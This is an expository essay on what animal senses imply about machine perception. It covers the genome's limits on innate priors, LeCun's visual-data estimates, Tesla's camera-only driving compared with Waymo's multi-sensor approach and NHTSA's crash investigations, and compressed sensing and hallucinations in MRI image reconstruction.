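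Bit rates leave out some of the eye's advantages. People can find their way in both starlight and direct sunlight, which is roughly a hundred million times brighter. The eye's rod cells, which handle dim light, can respond to a single photon. An ordinary camera sensor records a brightness range of perhaps a few thousand to one in a single exposure, so a photo of a scene with both deep shade and direct sun will often lose detail in the darkest or brightest areas. But the eye can take half an hour to adapt fully to the dark, while a camera can combine several exposures, and specialised detectors can also count single photons. Even so, a task that people manage with their eyes may be impossible with a particular cheap camera.

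### What evolution supplied

A bee's gauge and a spider's retina are useful only to an animal that knows how to use them, and much of this knowledge is present at birth. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, argues that most animal behaviour is innate rather than the result of clever learning. Spiders hatch ready to hunt, and a colt can walk within hours of birth. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of very different shapes, and young mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents.

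Zador then points out that the genome is too small to list every connection in the brain. The human genome has about 3 billion letters at 2 bits each, or 6 billion bits, which is less than a gigabyte. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ connections. Naming the target of one connection takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits, so a complete list would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times more than the genome holds (Zador rounds this to six orders of magnitude). The genome can only contain rules for wiring a brain, such as a pattern of connections that repeats across the whole visual cortex. He suggests that this limit may be helpful, because short rules are more likely to work in new situations. A follow-up paper, *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, models evolution as an outer loop around each animal's learning. Its results suggest that compressing a network's wiring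 into a small set of rules guides the network towards simple circuits it can reuse.

A genome holds less than a gigabyte of rules, which is enough to get a brain started, so the prior that a machine needs may be small too. But a short set of rules can be very hard to find, as the search for short programs in the alien-message contests showed. Evolution tested its rules over hundreds of millions of years on what Zador calls "countless quadrillions of individuals", each of which sensed the world for itself and either left offspring or didn't. The first premise of the optimistic argument therefore leaves out most of the data, because an ant with poor data about its current walk has also inherited the results of an enormous number of earlier walks.

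A neural network that needs millions of examples where a child needs three may not be a worse learner, since evolution has already shaped the child's brain. Zador says that training a network has to do the work of both evolution and childhood, and that "supervised evolution" would be about as good a name for it as supervised learning. He also wrote in 2019 that networks could not approach a four-year-old in language or reasoning. That is no longer a safe claim, but his point that animals get their prior from evolution does not depend on it.

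### What a four-year-old has seen

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, emphasises childhood instead. He argues that children learn how the world works from a huge amount of visual data, and that text is too thin a substitute. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, sets out an early version of the calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. Each optic nerve has about a million fibres, and LeCun assumed that each fibre carries 10 bytes per second:

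16,000 × 3,600 s × 2 million fibres × 10 bytes/s ≈ 10¹⁵ bytes

He put the training text of the largest language models at about 10¹³ bytes and said the child had seen 50 times more, though the rounded figures give a ratio of about 100. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he now puts all the text on the internet at about 10¹⁴ bytes and says the child has taken in about the same amount. The calculation above gives the 10¹⁴ figure if each fibre carries 1 byte per second instead of 10.

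The answer depends almost entirely on the rate chosen. The table applies several rates to the same 16,000 hours.

| Assumed rate for both eyes | Total by age four |
|---|---|
| 10 bits/s, the output rate in Zheng and Meister | 72 megabytes |
| 1 million bits/s, from *The restless brain* | 7 terabytes |
| 16 million bits/s, which matches LeCun's recent total | 115 terabytes |
| 160 million bits/s, LeCun's earlier assumption | 1,150 terabytes |
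| 200 million bits/s, the upper limit in Zheng and Meister | 1,440 terabytes |

The first row counts what a person can use or remember, and the others count signals that pass along the optic nerve. Nobody knows which is closer to the amount a child learns from. Most of the signals are repetitive, since a bedroom wall looks much the same from one second to the next. LeCun replies that a learner needs this redundancy when it teaches itself by predicting one part of its input from another, because it couldn't predict anything if every frame were unrelated to the last.

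Zheng and Meister are sceptical that much of this input ends up stored in the brain. In one experiment they discuss, kittens raised among vertical stripes saw lines only within a 40-degree range of angles, instead of the full 180 degrees. Even if the kittens' brains adapted perfectly, the change would amount to log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits, so weeks of visual experience may have taught this part of the brain almost nothing. The calculation doesn't cover other kinds of knowledge, such as what a child learns about cups breaking and milk spilling.

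Children who are blind from birth raise a different problem for LeCun, because they learn that cups break despite having none of the visual data in his sum. They can still hear, touch, pick things up and drop them, so their success supports his emphasis on vision less than his view that text isn't enough. It also suggests that the number of bytes matters less than whether a child can act and see, hear or feel the result.

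People also learn from relatively little language. Frank (2023) estimates that a 20-year-old who reads a lot has encountered up to about 400 million words. The 10¹³ word fragments in LeCun's early calculation come to about 7.5 trillion words, nearly 19,000 times as many. Frank adds that a child who has heard far less language than most can still learn the rules of a new board game. Machines lack what people are born with, and for now they seem to make up for it with more data.

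### What the existence proof covers

The narrow conclusion that an existence proof supports can be written as an inequality. An animal's success at a task puts an upper limit on the error that the best possible method would make:

lowest possible error ≤ the animal's error

With the same measurements, prior and actions, the lowest possible error is no higher than the animal's. It may be close to zero or almost as high as the animal's, and we can't tell which from the animal's success.

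The ants show why the error rate matters. Even for ants with normal legs, the middle half of the points where they began searching for the nest spanned 2.4 metres after a walk of only 10 metres. This is good enough because an ant that misses the nest can walk back and forth until it finds it. The same accuracy would be useless for a robot that had to put a key in a lock. Likewise, the success of human drivers doesn't show that cameras are enough to drive ten times more safely than people do.

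The tasks animals do well are also a biased sample of physical problems, because animals live where their senses are good enough for survival. Zheng and Meister make this point about speed. They argue that our ancestors could get by on 10 bits per second because the world they lived in changed slowly enough. Snails are adapted to an even slower environment and are too slow to cross a highway safely.

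Optimists can fairly reply that a machine never gets tired and can learn from far more experience than one animal. Suppose a ship's lookout fails to report 100 boats over a career, 70 because he is dozing or looking the other way and 30 because fog hides them. A machine with cameras no better than his eyes could catch most of the 70. The human error rate is therefore a poor guide to what human senses allow, and the difference could be large, since people use so little of what enters their eyes. Machines can also share what they learn, so 10,000 of them gain 10,000 years of experience in a single year. Zheng and Meister even say that machines will excel at any task people now perform, simply because computing power keeps doubling.

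The 30 boats in the fog are a harder problem, for the same reason as the obstacle in front of the saturated camera. Experience could teach a machine to slow down near the harbour mouth, where boats gather, but it would need radar or a foghorn to tell whether a boat was ahead on a particular night. Sharing experience doesn't remove a systematic error either. A million bees that pooled their measurements from the striped tunnel would still judge the food to be 70 metres away, unless some of them could see a landmark they knew.

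## Driving with cameras alone

Tesla has staked much of its business on the argument from animal senses. Its self-driving software relies on cameras, without lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and in 2021 Tesla also began to drop radar, which uses radio waves. Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving project, uses cameras, lidar and radar together. Both companies now run taxis with nobody at the wheel, so there are crash reports and mileage figures to compare, but these are weaker evidence about sensors than either company's publicity suggests.

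### Tesla's case

Miller's *Seeing Like a Sedan* describes Autonomy Day, the April 2019 event where Tesla explained its reasoning for relying on cameras. Musk called lidar "a fool's errand" and compared a car full of expensive sensors to a body with extra appendixes. Karpathy reminded the audience that they had driven there using eyes and a brain. "You were not shooting lasers out of your eyes," he said. He also argued that people built the roads for drivers who can see, so signs, traffic lights and lane markings carry information in visible light. He considered lidar a crutch that gave engineers a false sense of progress, because they still had to solve vision.

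The rest of the case concerned data. Miller estimates that in 2019 a Waymo car may have carried over $100,000 worth of sensors and computers, while Tesla's approach added perhaps $2,000 to the cost of a car. Tesla could therefore put cameras in every car it sold and let its customers collect the training data. It had over a billion miles from cars with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, compared with about 10 million for Waymo. Karpathy described a loop in which engineers find a situation the software handles badly, fetch similar examples from the fleet, retrain the network and send it back to the cars. He said this would work if the dataset was varied enough and the network good enough. On this view, the cameras already capture the information needed to drive, and the remaining problem is to improve the AI.

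The fleet has since become enormous. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States, quotes a Tesla post in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) claiming that the global fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes. That comes to about 206 million miles a day, roughly what Waymo's cars have driven without a human in their whole history. (The figure for Tesla covers all driving, including by people.)

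Musk gave another reason when Tesla turned its radars off. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes him as writing that "vision became so good that radar actually reduced SNR" (the signal-to-noise ratio). Adding a sensor can make estimates worse. Suppose a camera's distance estimates are typically wrong by 2 metres and a radar's by 10 metres, and the errors are independent. A plain average of the two is typically wrong by 5.1 metres. But if the software weights each sensor by its reliability, the error is 1.96 metres, slightly better than the camera alone. Software that correctly estimates each sensor's reliability can't lose accuracy by having another one, because it can always ignore it. So Musk's complaint may have been true of Tesla's software in 2021, but better AI would make it less true. Cost would then be the main reason to leave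 radar out.

Musk seems to have accepted part of this. He wrote in a private message that high-resolution radar with vision would be better than vision alone, but maintained that no satisfactory radar was available at the time, according to *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 快科技 that relays a report by the news site Electrek.

Musk's forecasts have a poor record. In 2019 he predicted that over a million Teslas would have complete self-driving features and hardware by mid-2020. Miller notes that this had not happened by late 2025, and that throughout the early 2020s Musk had promised full self-driving by the end of the year. Tesla started a robotaxi pilot in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in the passenger seat of each car. Its Cybercab, a taxi without a steering wheel, began commercial service there on 3 September 2026, according to NHTSA's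 *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). A month later, NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) put the number of Tesla robotaxis at about 1,000.

Musk underestimated the problem, but the cameras weren't necessarily to blame for the delay. Google's project, which started in 2009 with lidar, radar, cameras and detailed maps, also took far longer than a year or two to produce a driverless taxi.

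### Getting distance out of a picture

A camera doesn't record distance, so the software has to infer it. The simplest clue is size. An object of height H at a distance Z has an image of height

h = f × H ÷ Z

where f is the focal length of the lens, measured in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 1.5 metres tall and 100 metres away is 15 pixels high. A network that has learned how tall cars are can turn this round and calculate the distance from one frame. An error of one pixel then shifts the answer by about 7 metres. At 50 metres the same error costs less than 2 metres, and at 200 metres it costs about 27, because the error grows with the square of the distance.

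The height H comes from the prior, so the method's accuracy is limited by what the network has learned about the object. Without that prior, the scale is as ambiguous as it was for the falling apple.

Motion gives the software a second clue. As the car approaches an obstacle at speed V, the image grows, and dividing its height by its rate of growth gives

h ÷ (growth of h per second) = Z ÷ V

The right-hand side is the time left until a collision. The object's true height no longer appears in the equation, so the software can calculate how soon the car will hit an object without identifying it, which is very useful when the object is something unexpected, such as a mattress that has fallen off a lorry.

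But the growth takes time to measure. A car travelling at 30 metres per second, about 67 miles an hour, will reach a stationary vehicle 100 metres ahead in 3.3 seconds. At 30 frames a second, the vehicle's image grows by 0.15 pixels from one frame to the next. After ten frames it has grown by 1.7 pixels, and the car is 10 metres closer. Software can measure changes smaller than a pixel by comparing many edges at once, but it generally needs several frames to do this well.

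Ernst Dickmanns, a German engineer, ran into this problem in the 1990s. In 1995 his camera-guided car travelled 1,600 kilometres on public roads and drove itself 95% of the time. Miller explains that it judged distance by comparing frames, so it was dangerously slow to react when another car cut in ahead. A modern network can recognise a car cutting in from the first frame and estimate its distance from its size. Learning has removed much of Dickmanns' difficulty without a new kind of sensor, which is evidence for Tesla's side.

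Lidar gets the distance by timing an echo. If a pulse of light returns after a time t, then

Z = c × t ÷ 2

where c is the speed of light. An echo from 100 metres away arrives after 667 billionths of a second. Mistiming it by one billionth puts the distance out by 15 centimetres, whether the object is 20 metres away or 200, and whatever it is.

Radar can also measure closing speed directly, because an approaching object raises the frequency of the echo. For a typical car radar at 77 gigahertz, a closing speed of 30 metres per second raises the frequency by about 15,400 cycles per second, so the software doesn't have to wait for the object to grow in a camera image. The waves are about 4 millimetres long, several hundred times the size of a fog droplet, and pass through fog fairly easily. Visible light and the infrared light of a lidar don't, so a lidar is much less help in fog than in darkness.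 But radar produces a coarse picture, picks up stray reflections, and can't pick out the writing on a sign.

Lidar could also help cars that don't carry it. A company could fit lidar to a few hundred test cars, record true distances alongside the video, and train a camera network on both. Customers' cars could then use what the network learned to correct many bad distance estimates in clear pictures, though not in saturated ones.

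### Waymo's case

In August 2026, Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told Y Combinator's Startup School that human drivers are a "proof of existence" for driving by sight. He said cameras are a reasonable choice for a company that wants roughly human performance or a driver-assistance product. But he expects camera-only systems to improve fast and then stall, because "weak sensing" makes the safety curve flatten too early for a car that must be far safer than people with nobody supervising it. He also argued that different sensors protect a car against physical mishaps, such as a leaf on a lens, and that the price of lidar is a weak objection because it keeps falling. Slashdot's *Waymo CEO Explains Why Camera-Only Self-Driving Falls Short* reproduces Electrek's account of the talk.

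He concedes as much as an existence proof can support. Tesla can reply that human performance is a low bar, as it was with the dozing ship's lookout. NHTSA quotes another Tesla post, in which the company points out that a computer never gets sleepy. Dolgov and Tesla could agree on both points and still disagree about where the curve flattens.

Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, put the case more bluntly in an interview for Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*: "If you just can't see it, the AI can't do much." This is the data-processing inequality in everyday words, but Waymo's cars also have detailed maps. Waymo calls these maps a "prior" in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* and says they help in poor visibility. The maps can show where a lane goes even when the car's sensors can't detect the markings.

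Musk rejected such maps in 2019, arguing that a car that needs them will fail when the road changes. Waymo says its cars use the map as one more input and focus on whatever is new, such as a temporary stop sign. A map still won't show a lorry that has broken down in the lane.

Waymo has an obvious interest in arguing that cameras aren't enough. Axios points out that the safety standards Waymo wants regulators to adopt would favour the company with the longest head start. Waymo's main evidence is data from more than 200 million miles of driving, which it calls clear, but its cars drove those miles with cameras, lidar and radar. The data show that the combination works, but not whether cameras alone would have been enough.

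The missing test is an ablation, in which engineers remove a sensor and measure the change. Thirumalai told Axios that Waymo had done something like this while training its models, and that visibility was far better with all three kinds of sensor than with any removed. Neither the interview nor Waymo's post gives figures, such as how many metres of sight the cars lost or how many more crashes they had in simulation. It also matters how Waymo removed the sensors, because a model that learned to drive with lidar will drive worse without it than a model that never had it. A fair test would require training a second model from the start on cameras alone, with as much data and effort as the first.

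Older evidence for combining sensors comes from desert races that the Pentagon's research agency organised. In 2004 the most successful entrant, Sandstorm, got 7.4 miles along a 142-mile course. A year later Stanley completed all 132 miles of a new course. Both vehicles had cameras, lidar and radar. Miller credits Stanley's win to software that merged the readings into one consistent model of its surroundings, so that radar could still register metal obstacles when dust blocked the cameras and lidar. This supports both sides of the debate, because radar mattered in the dust, but Sandstorm also had radar and got stuck on a rock without good enough software.

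### Nine crashes in poor visibility

An NHTSA investigation of Full Self-Driving (FSD), the more advanced of Tesla's driver-assistance systems, is the closest look at what happens when Tesla's cameras can't see. FSD steers and brakes, but a person has to watch the road and take over when necessary. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, EA26002 (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). It covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA is concerned about ordinary conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust.

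The alleged defect is that FSD fails to detect when its cameras can't see clearly. When Tesla began to drop radar in 2021, it installed software to detect poor visibility. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this software either missed the problem or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's answers also revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

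Better AI should help with this. Tesla began work on an improved detector in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the new version might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes but would not have in the other six. A later version might do better.

The system also has to recognise poor visibility early enough for the driver to respond. A car at 30 metres per second needs about 64 metres to stop even if it brakes hard at once. A driver who has been looking at the scenery will take a second or more to react, and the car travels another 30 metres in each second of delay. NHTSA has therefore asked Tesla how long FSD takes to recognise poor visibility after it first comes into view, and which conditions it can't recognise at all. It has also asked why Tesla changed the warning from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime.

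Tesla says it can recover more information from the cameras themselves. A second NHTSA document with the same title, which closed the first stage of the investigation, mentions a claim from an April 2025 earnings call that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the loss of performance in glare. Judging by the name, the network seems to receive the sensor's raw readings rather than a finished picture. This could well help, because turning raw readings into a picture can discard information, often in shadows and highlights. It can't help where the sensor itself has saturated. NHTSA has asked for a technical description and test results.

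More cautious software also has the drawback of braking unnecessarily, as Tesla discovered when it dropped radar. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) concerns "phantom braking", in which Teslas slowed by 10 to 20 miles an hour on fast roads with nothing in front of them, often in sunshine with shadows across the road. After removing duplicates, NHTSA counted about 25,900 reports for 695,000 cars. The timing in Tesla's data partly matched the switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Tesla sent out two software updates in early 2022, and reports eventually fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. NHTSA found no collisions and closed the case.

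This is the closest thing available to a before-and-after test of radar, and on the whole it favours Tesla. Radar could have helped tell a shadow from a lorry, but software seems to have largely solved the problem without it. Complaints are an imperfect measure, though, because they also rose whenever the subject was in the news. The cars may also brake at shadows less often because they have become slower to brake at anything, rather than better at telling shadows from obstacles. To distinguish these explanations, NHTSA has asked Tesla how many real hazards the software missed before and after each change.

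NHTSA has also asked Tesla for everything connected with an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", which the agency thinks may bear on the company's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The document's contents are not public, and Playtech's *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”* points out that the title could be literal, ironic or about some narrow technical case. Tesla's answers were due in August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including this one. After a crash in mid-October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* described the investigation as still running. Outsiders may not learn much from Tesla's answers, because Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*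 found that nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's page were either blacked out or contained Tesla's requests to black them out.

We can't tell from nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles whether FSD crashes more often than people do in poor visibility. For that we would need the number of miles FSD has driven in fog, glare and dust, and the number of crashes people have per mile in the same conditions. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage by driving mode, but not by visibility. The count of nine may also be too low. NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's records could have led to under-reporting, and it is examining six more recent incidents.

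A crash involving a camera-only car does not show that another sensor would have prevented it. Miller cites two fatal crashes in Florida, in 2016 and 2019, in which Teslas on Autopilot drove into the sides of white lorries under a bright sky. Both happened before Tesla dropped radar, though they seem to illustrate what cameras miss. In the October 2026 crash that Digital Trends describes, a Tesla drove past cones and flares on a closed motorway in California and hit a parked police car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was on or that the cameras missed anything.

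### What the two fleets' records can show

It would be simplest to compare Waymo's crashes per mile with Tesla's. The available figures don't allow this.

| Record | Miles or vehicles | Reported outcome | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, nobody driving | over 200 million miles | Waymo says it is making roads safer | the same cars without lidar or radar |
| Tesla robotaxis, no safety monitor | 3.11 million miles | no injuries, according to Tesla | a longer record |
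| Tesla robotaxis, all | about 1,000 vehicles | 43 crash reports | miles with a safety monitor |
| FSD in poor visibility | 3.2 million vehicles | nine crashes, one fatal | miles in fog, glare and dust |

AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* takes the 3.11 million miles from Tesla's own safety report for January to mid-October 2026. Driving that far without injuring anyone is encouraging, but the distance is short. If the robotaxis injured someone once every million miles on average, they would have only about a 4% chance of covering that distance without an injury, so the true injury rate is probably lower than one per million miles. At one injury every three million miles, the chance would be about 35%. The record provides almost no evidence about deaths. American drivers average a little over one death per 100 million miles, so even an ordinary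 human driver would probably cover three million miles without one. Waymo's 200 million miles are enough to start comparing its death rate with that of human drivers.

The claim of no injuries may also depend on which trips Tesla counts. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* lists a federal report from September 2026 about a robotaxi in Dallas that hit a pothole at about 29 miles an hour. One of the two passengers later said they had sought medical care. If a safety monitor was on board, Tesla would not include the trip in its figure.

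The 43 crash reports include cars with safety monitors but the 3.11 million miles do not, so dividing one by the other would give a meaningless crash rate. Most of the crashes were trivial. The median speed beforehand was 1 mile an hour, and UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months* puts the highest at 29. None happened on a highway, because Tesla keeps these cars on slower streets and in car parks. In two of the four Cybercab crashes in the taxi service, another vehicle hit a Cybercab that had stopped. In a third, a Cybercab drove into a large pothole full of water. That may be a sensor problem that lidar wouldn't solve either, since a laser is unlikely to detect the bottom of a muddy puddle.

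Four other Cybercabs crashed in September with a test driver at the wheel, one at 53 miles an hour in Philadelphia. Tesla withheld the descriptions of all four crashes as confidential, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the cameras missed something, the software misjudged what they recorded, or another driver was at fault. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found the same problem in the records of three deaths.

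FSD in customers' cars has a much longer record, but a person supervises it. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter by a critic of Tesla, counts 950 crashes in the first nine months of 2026 in which a driver-assistance system was in use and airbags went off, and argues that crashes have risen faster than mileage. City streets, where driving is harder, made up 42% of FSD's miles in Tesla's October report, up from 36% a year earlier, so the crash rate could have risen even if the software had not become worse on any street.

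Even complete figures from both companies would not isolate the effect of lidar and radar. Waymo's cars also have detailed maps and a separate safety system that checks every planned path against the laws of physics and traffic rules. They have far more driverless experience than Tesla's, and they operate in different places. If Waymo had half as many injuries per mile as Tesla, the maps, the checking system or the choice of streets might account for the whole difference. If the two rates were equal, lidar might still be helping Waymo in harder traffic. To isolate the effect, one company would have to run versions of its own car with and without lidar and radar on the same roads.

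### A better model on the same cameras

Tesla can run half of this experiment with each software update, because the cameras stay the same. Version 15 of FSD began to reach customers in November 2026. According to Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), it has a new vision network trained on millions of internet videos. Tesla says this cuts the rate of critical interventions by a factor of 25. These are cases in which the driver must step in to prevent something dangerous.

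The Turkish newspaper Sözcü, in *Tesla yeni yazılımını tanıttı*, notes that Tesla has not explained how it calculated the figure. If the figure is right, it is strong evidence that the AI was the weak point. A 25-fold drop would mean that 96% of the earlier critical interventions could have been avoided without a new sensor. Adding other people's videos to the prior would have helped more than many engineers expected a laser sensor to help.

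An average can also hide the limit that Dolgov described. A fleet might need 1,000 critical interventions a month, 950 in clear conditions and 50 in blinding glare or thick fog. If a new model cut the first group by a factor of 25, to 38, but did nothing for the second, the total would fall to 88, an eleven-fold improvement. An equally large advance in the next model would cut the 38 to about 2, but the total would fall only to 52. No later model could bring it below 50, because the interventions in glare and fog would remain.

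Tesla could settle much of the dispute by publishing interventions per mile for each version of FSD, separately for clear weather, darkness, glare and fog. If the rates for glare and fog keep falling as fast as the others, the cameras were recording more than the earlier software could use. If they level off while the others keep falling, the missing information is probably not in the images. Tesla would also have to publish the cars' speeds, because a car can avoid a crash in fog by crawling or by parking until the fog lifts. Safety wouldn't level off in that case, but passengers would wait longer for their taxi, when the same car with radar might have been able to keep going.

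Very capable AI would also be constrained by time. Waymo reports that models able to reason in words about an unusual scene, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand, are still too slow to control a car from moment to moment, so its cars use them for advice and use faster networks to steer. Faster chips should ease this. But in the earlier example, the car was 100 metres, or 3.3 seconds, from the stationary vehicle. Hard braking from that speed takes 64 metres, which leaves 1.2 seconds to see the vehicle, work out what it is and decide to stop.

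## Reconstructing images and signals that were only partly measured

Medical imaging allows a cleaner version of the sensor-removal test that would settle much of the argument about cars. Researchers can take a complete magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan, delete most of the raw data, have an AI reconstruct the image from the rest, and compare the result with the original. Hospitals want this to work because patients have to lie still for minutes at a time, and faster scans shorten waiting lists.

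### Two numbers that add up to ten

Mathematicians call such a task an inverse problem and write it as

y = Ax + noise

Here x is the scene, written as a list of numbers such as the brightness of each pixel. A is the instrument, which turns a scene into readings, and y is the list of readings. The task is to recover x from y.

Take a scene of only two numbers and an instrument that records their sum. If the reading is 10, the numbers could be 3 and 7, or 10 and 0, or −90 and 100. Adding any amount t to the first number and subtracting it from the second leaves the reading unchanged:

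(x₁ + t) + (x₂ − t) = x₁ + x₂

The null space of A consists of the changes to the scene that A maps to zero. These changes do not affect y, so a reconstruction's values for this part of the scene come from the prior.

A good prior helps a great deal. Someone who knows that one of the numbers is zero has only two candidates left, (10, 0) and (0, 10), but can't tell from the reading which is right. Answering (5, 5) would halve the largest possible error, but that answer is certainly wrong. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) builds on a general form of this limit. If two possible scenes can produce the same reading, every method has a worst-case error of at least half the distance between them.

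### When a few measurements are enough

Prior knowledge sometimes rules out all but one of the scenes that fit the measurements. Compressed sensing uses this to recover a scene exactly from far fewer measurements than unknowns, if the scene is sparse, meaning that most of the numbers describing it are zero.

Suppose 100 cells stand in a row and only one has anything in it. The instrument takes two measurements. The first adds up all the cells, and the second multiplies each cell by its position before adding:

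y₁ = x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀₀ = 10

y₂ = 1x₁ + 2x₂ + … + 100x₁₀₀ = 370

Dividing the second reading by the first gives 37, so cell 37 contains 10, and two measurements were enough to recover all 100 unknowns. But if cells 30 and 44 each contain 5, the readings are also 10 and 370, and the same method puts 10 in cell 37, which is empty.

Two scenes with at most k non-zero cells each can differ in at most 2k cells. The readings therefore identify the scene exactly when no change to 2k or fewer cells lies in the null space. This takes at least 2k measurements, and each should mix many cells, because measuring only two cells out of 100 would usually give two zeros.

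Noise makes the condition stricter. If the first reading is 10.2 instead of 10, the division gives 36.3 and the method picks the wrong cell. Engineers take more measurements than the minimum so that different sparse scenes give clearly different readings. If each measurement is a random mixture of the n cells, a number of measurements proportional to k × log(n/k) is enough. Trying every combination of cells would take far too long, so the software looks for the scene with the smallest sum of absolute values that fits the readings. Under slightly stronger conditions, that scene is also the sparsest one that fits.

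MRI is well suited to compressed sensing. A scanner measures spatial frequencies, from broad bands of light and dark to fine stripes, and each measurement combines information from every part of the slice. A fairly short list of numbers can describe the image, even though it isn't mostly zeros. Photographs compress well for the same reason. In *The current status of AI accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use*, Haller and colleagues (2025) recall that radiologists at first feared compressed sensing would create false structures, and that it is now standard and largely uncontroversial. This supports the optimists' case, since better mathematics replaced a lot of scanning, although engineers also had to change which frequencies the scanner measured.

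### Learning from noisy pictures alone

A neural network can learn a much richer prior than "mostly zeros". Researchers usually train one on pairs of pictures, one corrupted and one clean, but clean pictures can be hard or impossible to get. *Noise2Noise* (Lehtinen, Munkberg and colleagues, 2018) showed that a second noisy picture of the same scene can often replace the clean one.

The reason is a property of squared error, the penalty that most such training uses. Let f be the network's output for one pixel and y the target it should match. Averaged over all the targets that can go with the same input, the penalty is

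E[(f − y)²] = (f − E[y])² + Var(y)

where E means "average" and Var(y) is the spread of the targets. The network can't change the spread, so it does best by making f equal to the average target. If each target is the true brightness x plus random noise e that averages zero, then

E[y] = E[x + e] = x

and the network learns to output the clean value without ever receiving one. The noise in the target must be independent of the noise in the input, or the network could learn to predict it. If every target also has a systematic error b, the same step gives

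E[y] = E[x + b + e] = x + b

and the network learns to reproduce b along with the scene, however many pictures it trains on.

Lehtinen and colleagues tested whether a network can learn to remove noise from photographs when the target images it learns to reproduce are noisy too. They used 50,000 photographs with artificial noise. The network averaged 31.63 decibels with clean targets and 31.61 with noisy ones, where higher is better, and the difference was no larger than the variation between training runs. They then compared two ways of using 2,000 exposures. Taking two noisy pictures of each of 1,000 scenes gave better results than taking 20 pictures of each of 100 scenes and averaging 19 of them into a clean target. For this kind of noise, a laboratory that can take only a limited number of pictures would do better to photograph more scenes than to produce clean targets.

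Training can still correct for some errors that don't average to zero. When Lehtinen and colleagues covered their pictures with random scraps of text, training with squared error pulled each pixel towards the average colour of the text. Absolute error aims at the median instead, which is the true colour as long as text covers the pixel less than half the time. Choosing the right penalty therefore requires knowing what kind of error is present. Saturation also shifts the average, because the sensor cuts off the brightest readings. Lehtinen and colleagues considered this a minor limitation because photographers avoid overexposure, but a car's camera can't avoid it when the car is driving into a low sun.

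*Lightweight Data-Free Denoising for Detail-Preserving Biomedical Image Restoration* (2025) points out that it is often impractical or costly to take a second noisy image that lines up pixel for pixel with the first, especially in biology and medicine.

### Blurred averages and invented details

The averaging that removes noise also blurs details the instrument didn't record. If an edge could be in any of five places, squared-error training produces a smear across all five, for the same reason that (5, 5) was the cautious answer earlier. Developers can get a sharper picture by training the network to draw one plausible edge, but that edge may be in the wrong place. Researchers call realistic details that aren't in the scene hallucinations.

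Iagaru and colleagues produced false digits under controlled conditions. They shrank images of handwritten digits from 28 pixels square to 12 and trained networks to restore them, leaving every 1, 3 and 4 out of the training data. With no added noise, the network restored the first 100 test images almost perfectly, including the digits left out of training. No two digits in the dataset had exactly the same shrunken version, so the information needed to tell them apart was still there. But the closest shrunken versions were only 0.2 to 0.4 units apart, and adding noise led to errors such as a 4 restored as a convincing 9. Noise of 0.3 units, which is tiny compared with the image as a whole, led to some false digits, and noise of 0.6 units led to more.

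This is a better guide than counting pixels. The optimists were right that a fifth of the pixels were enough for the noiseless images, but they were wrong once the noise was as large as the gap between neighbouring digits.

Iagaru and colleagues also prove that some invention is unavoidable if a method always returns a realistic image, always fits the readings to within the noise, and settles on a narrow range of answers. The invented details can be up to about half the distance between the two most different scenes that fit the readings. More training does not change this. The remedies are to take different measurements or to narrow the set of possible scenes. The theorem concerns the worst case, though, so it gives rare scenes the same importance as common ones. A network that usually returns the common scene may do very well on average, but in a hospital the rare scene may be the patient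 with a tumour.

An earlier paper, *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues, 2020), explains why software can catch only some of these errors. A false detail in a part of the scene that the scanner measured conflicts with the raw data, so the software can correct it. But if the detail lies in the null space, the part the scanner could not measure, it fits the raw data perfectly. The paper's method needs the true image to map such errors, which limits its use in a clinic.

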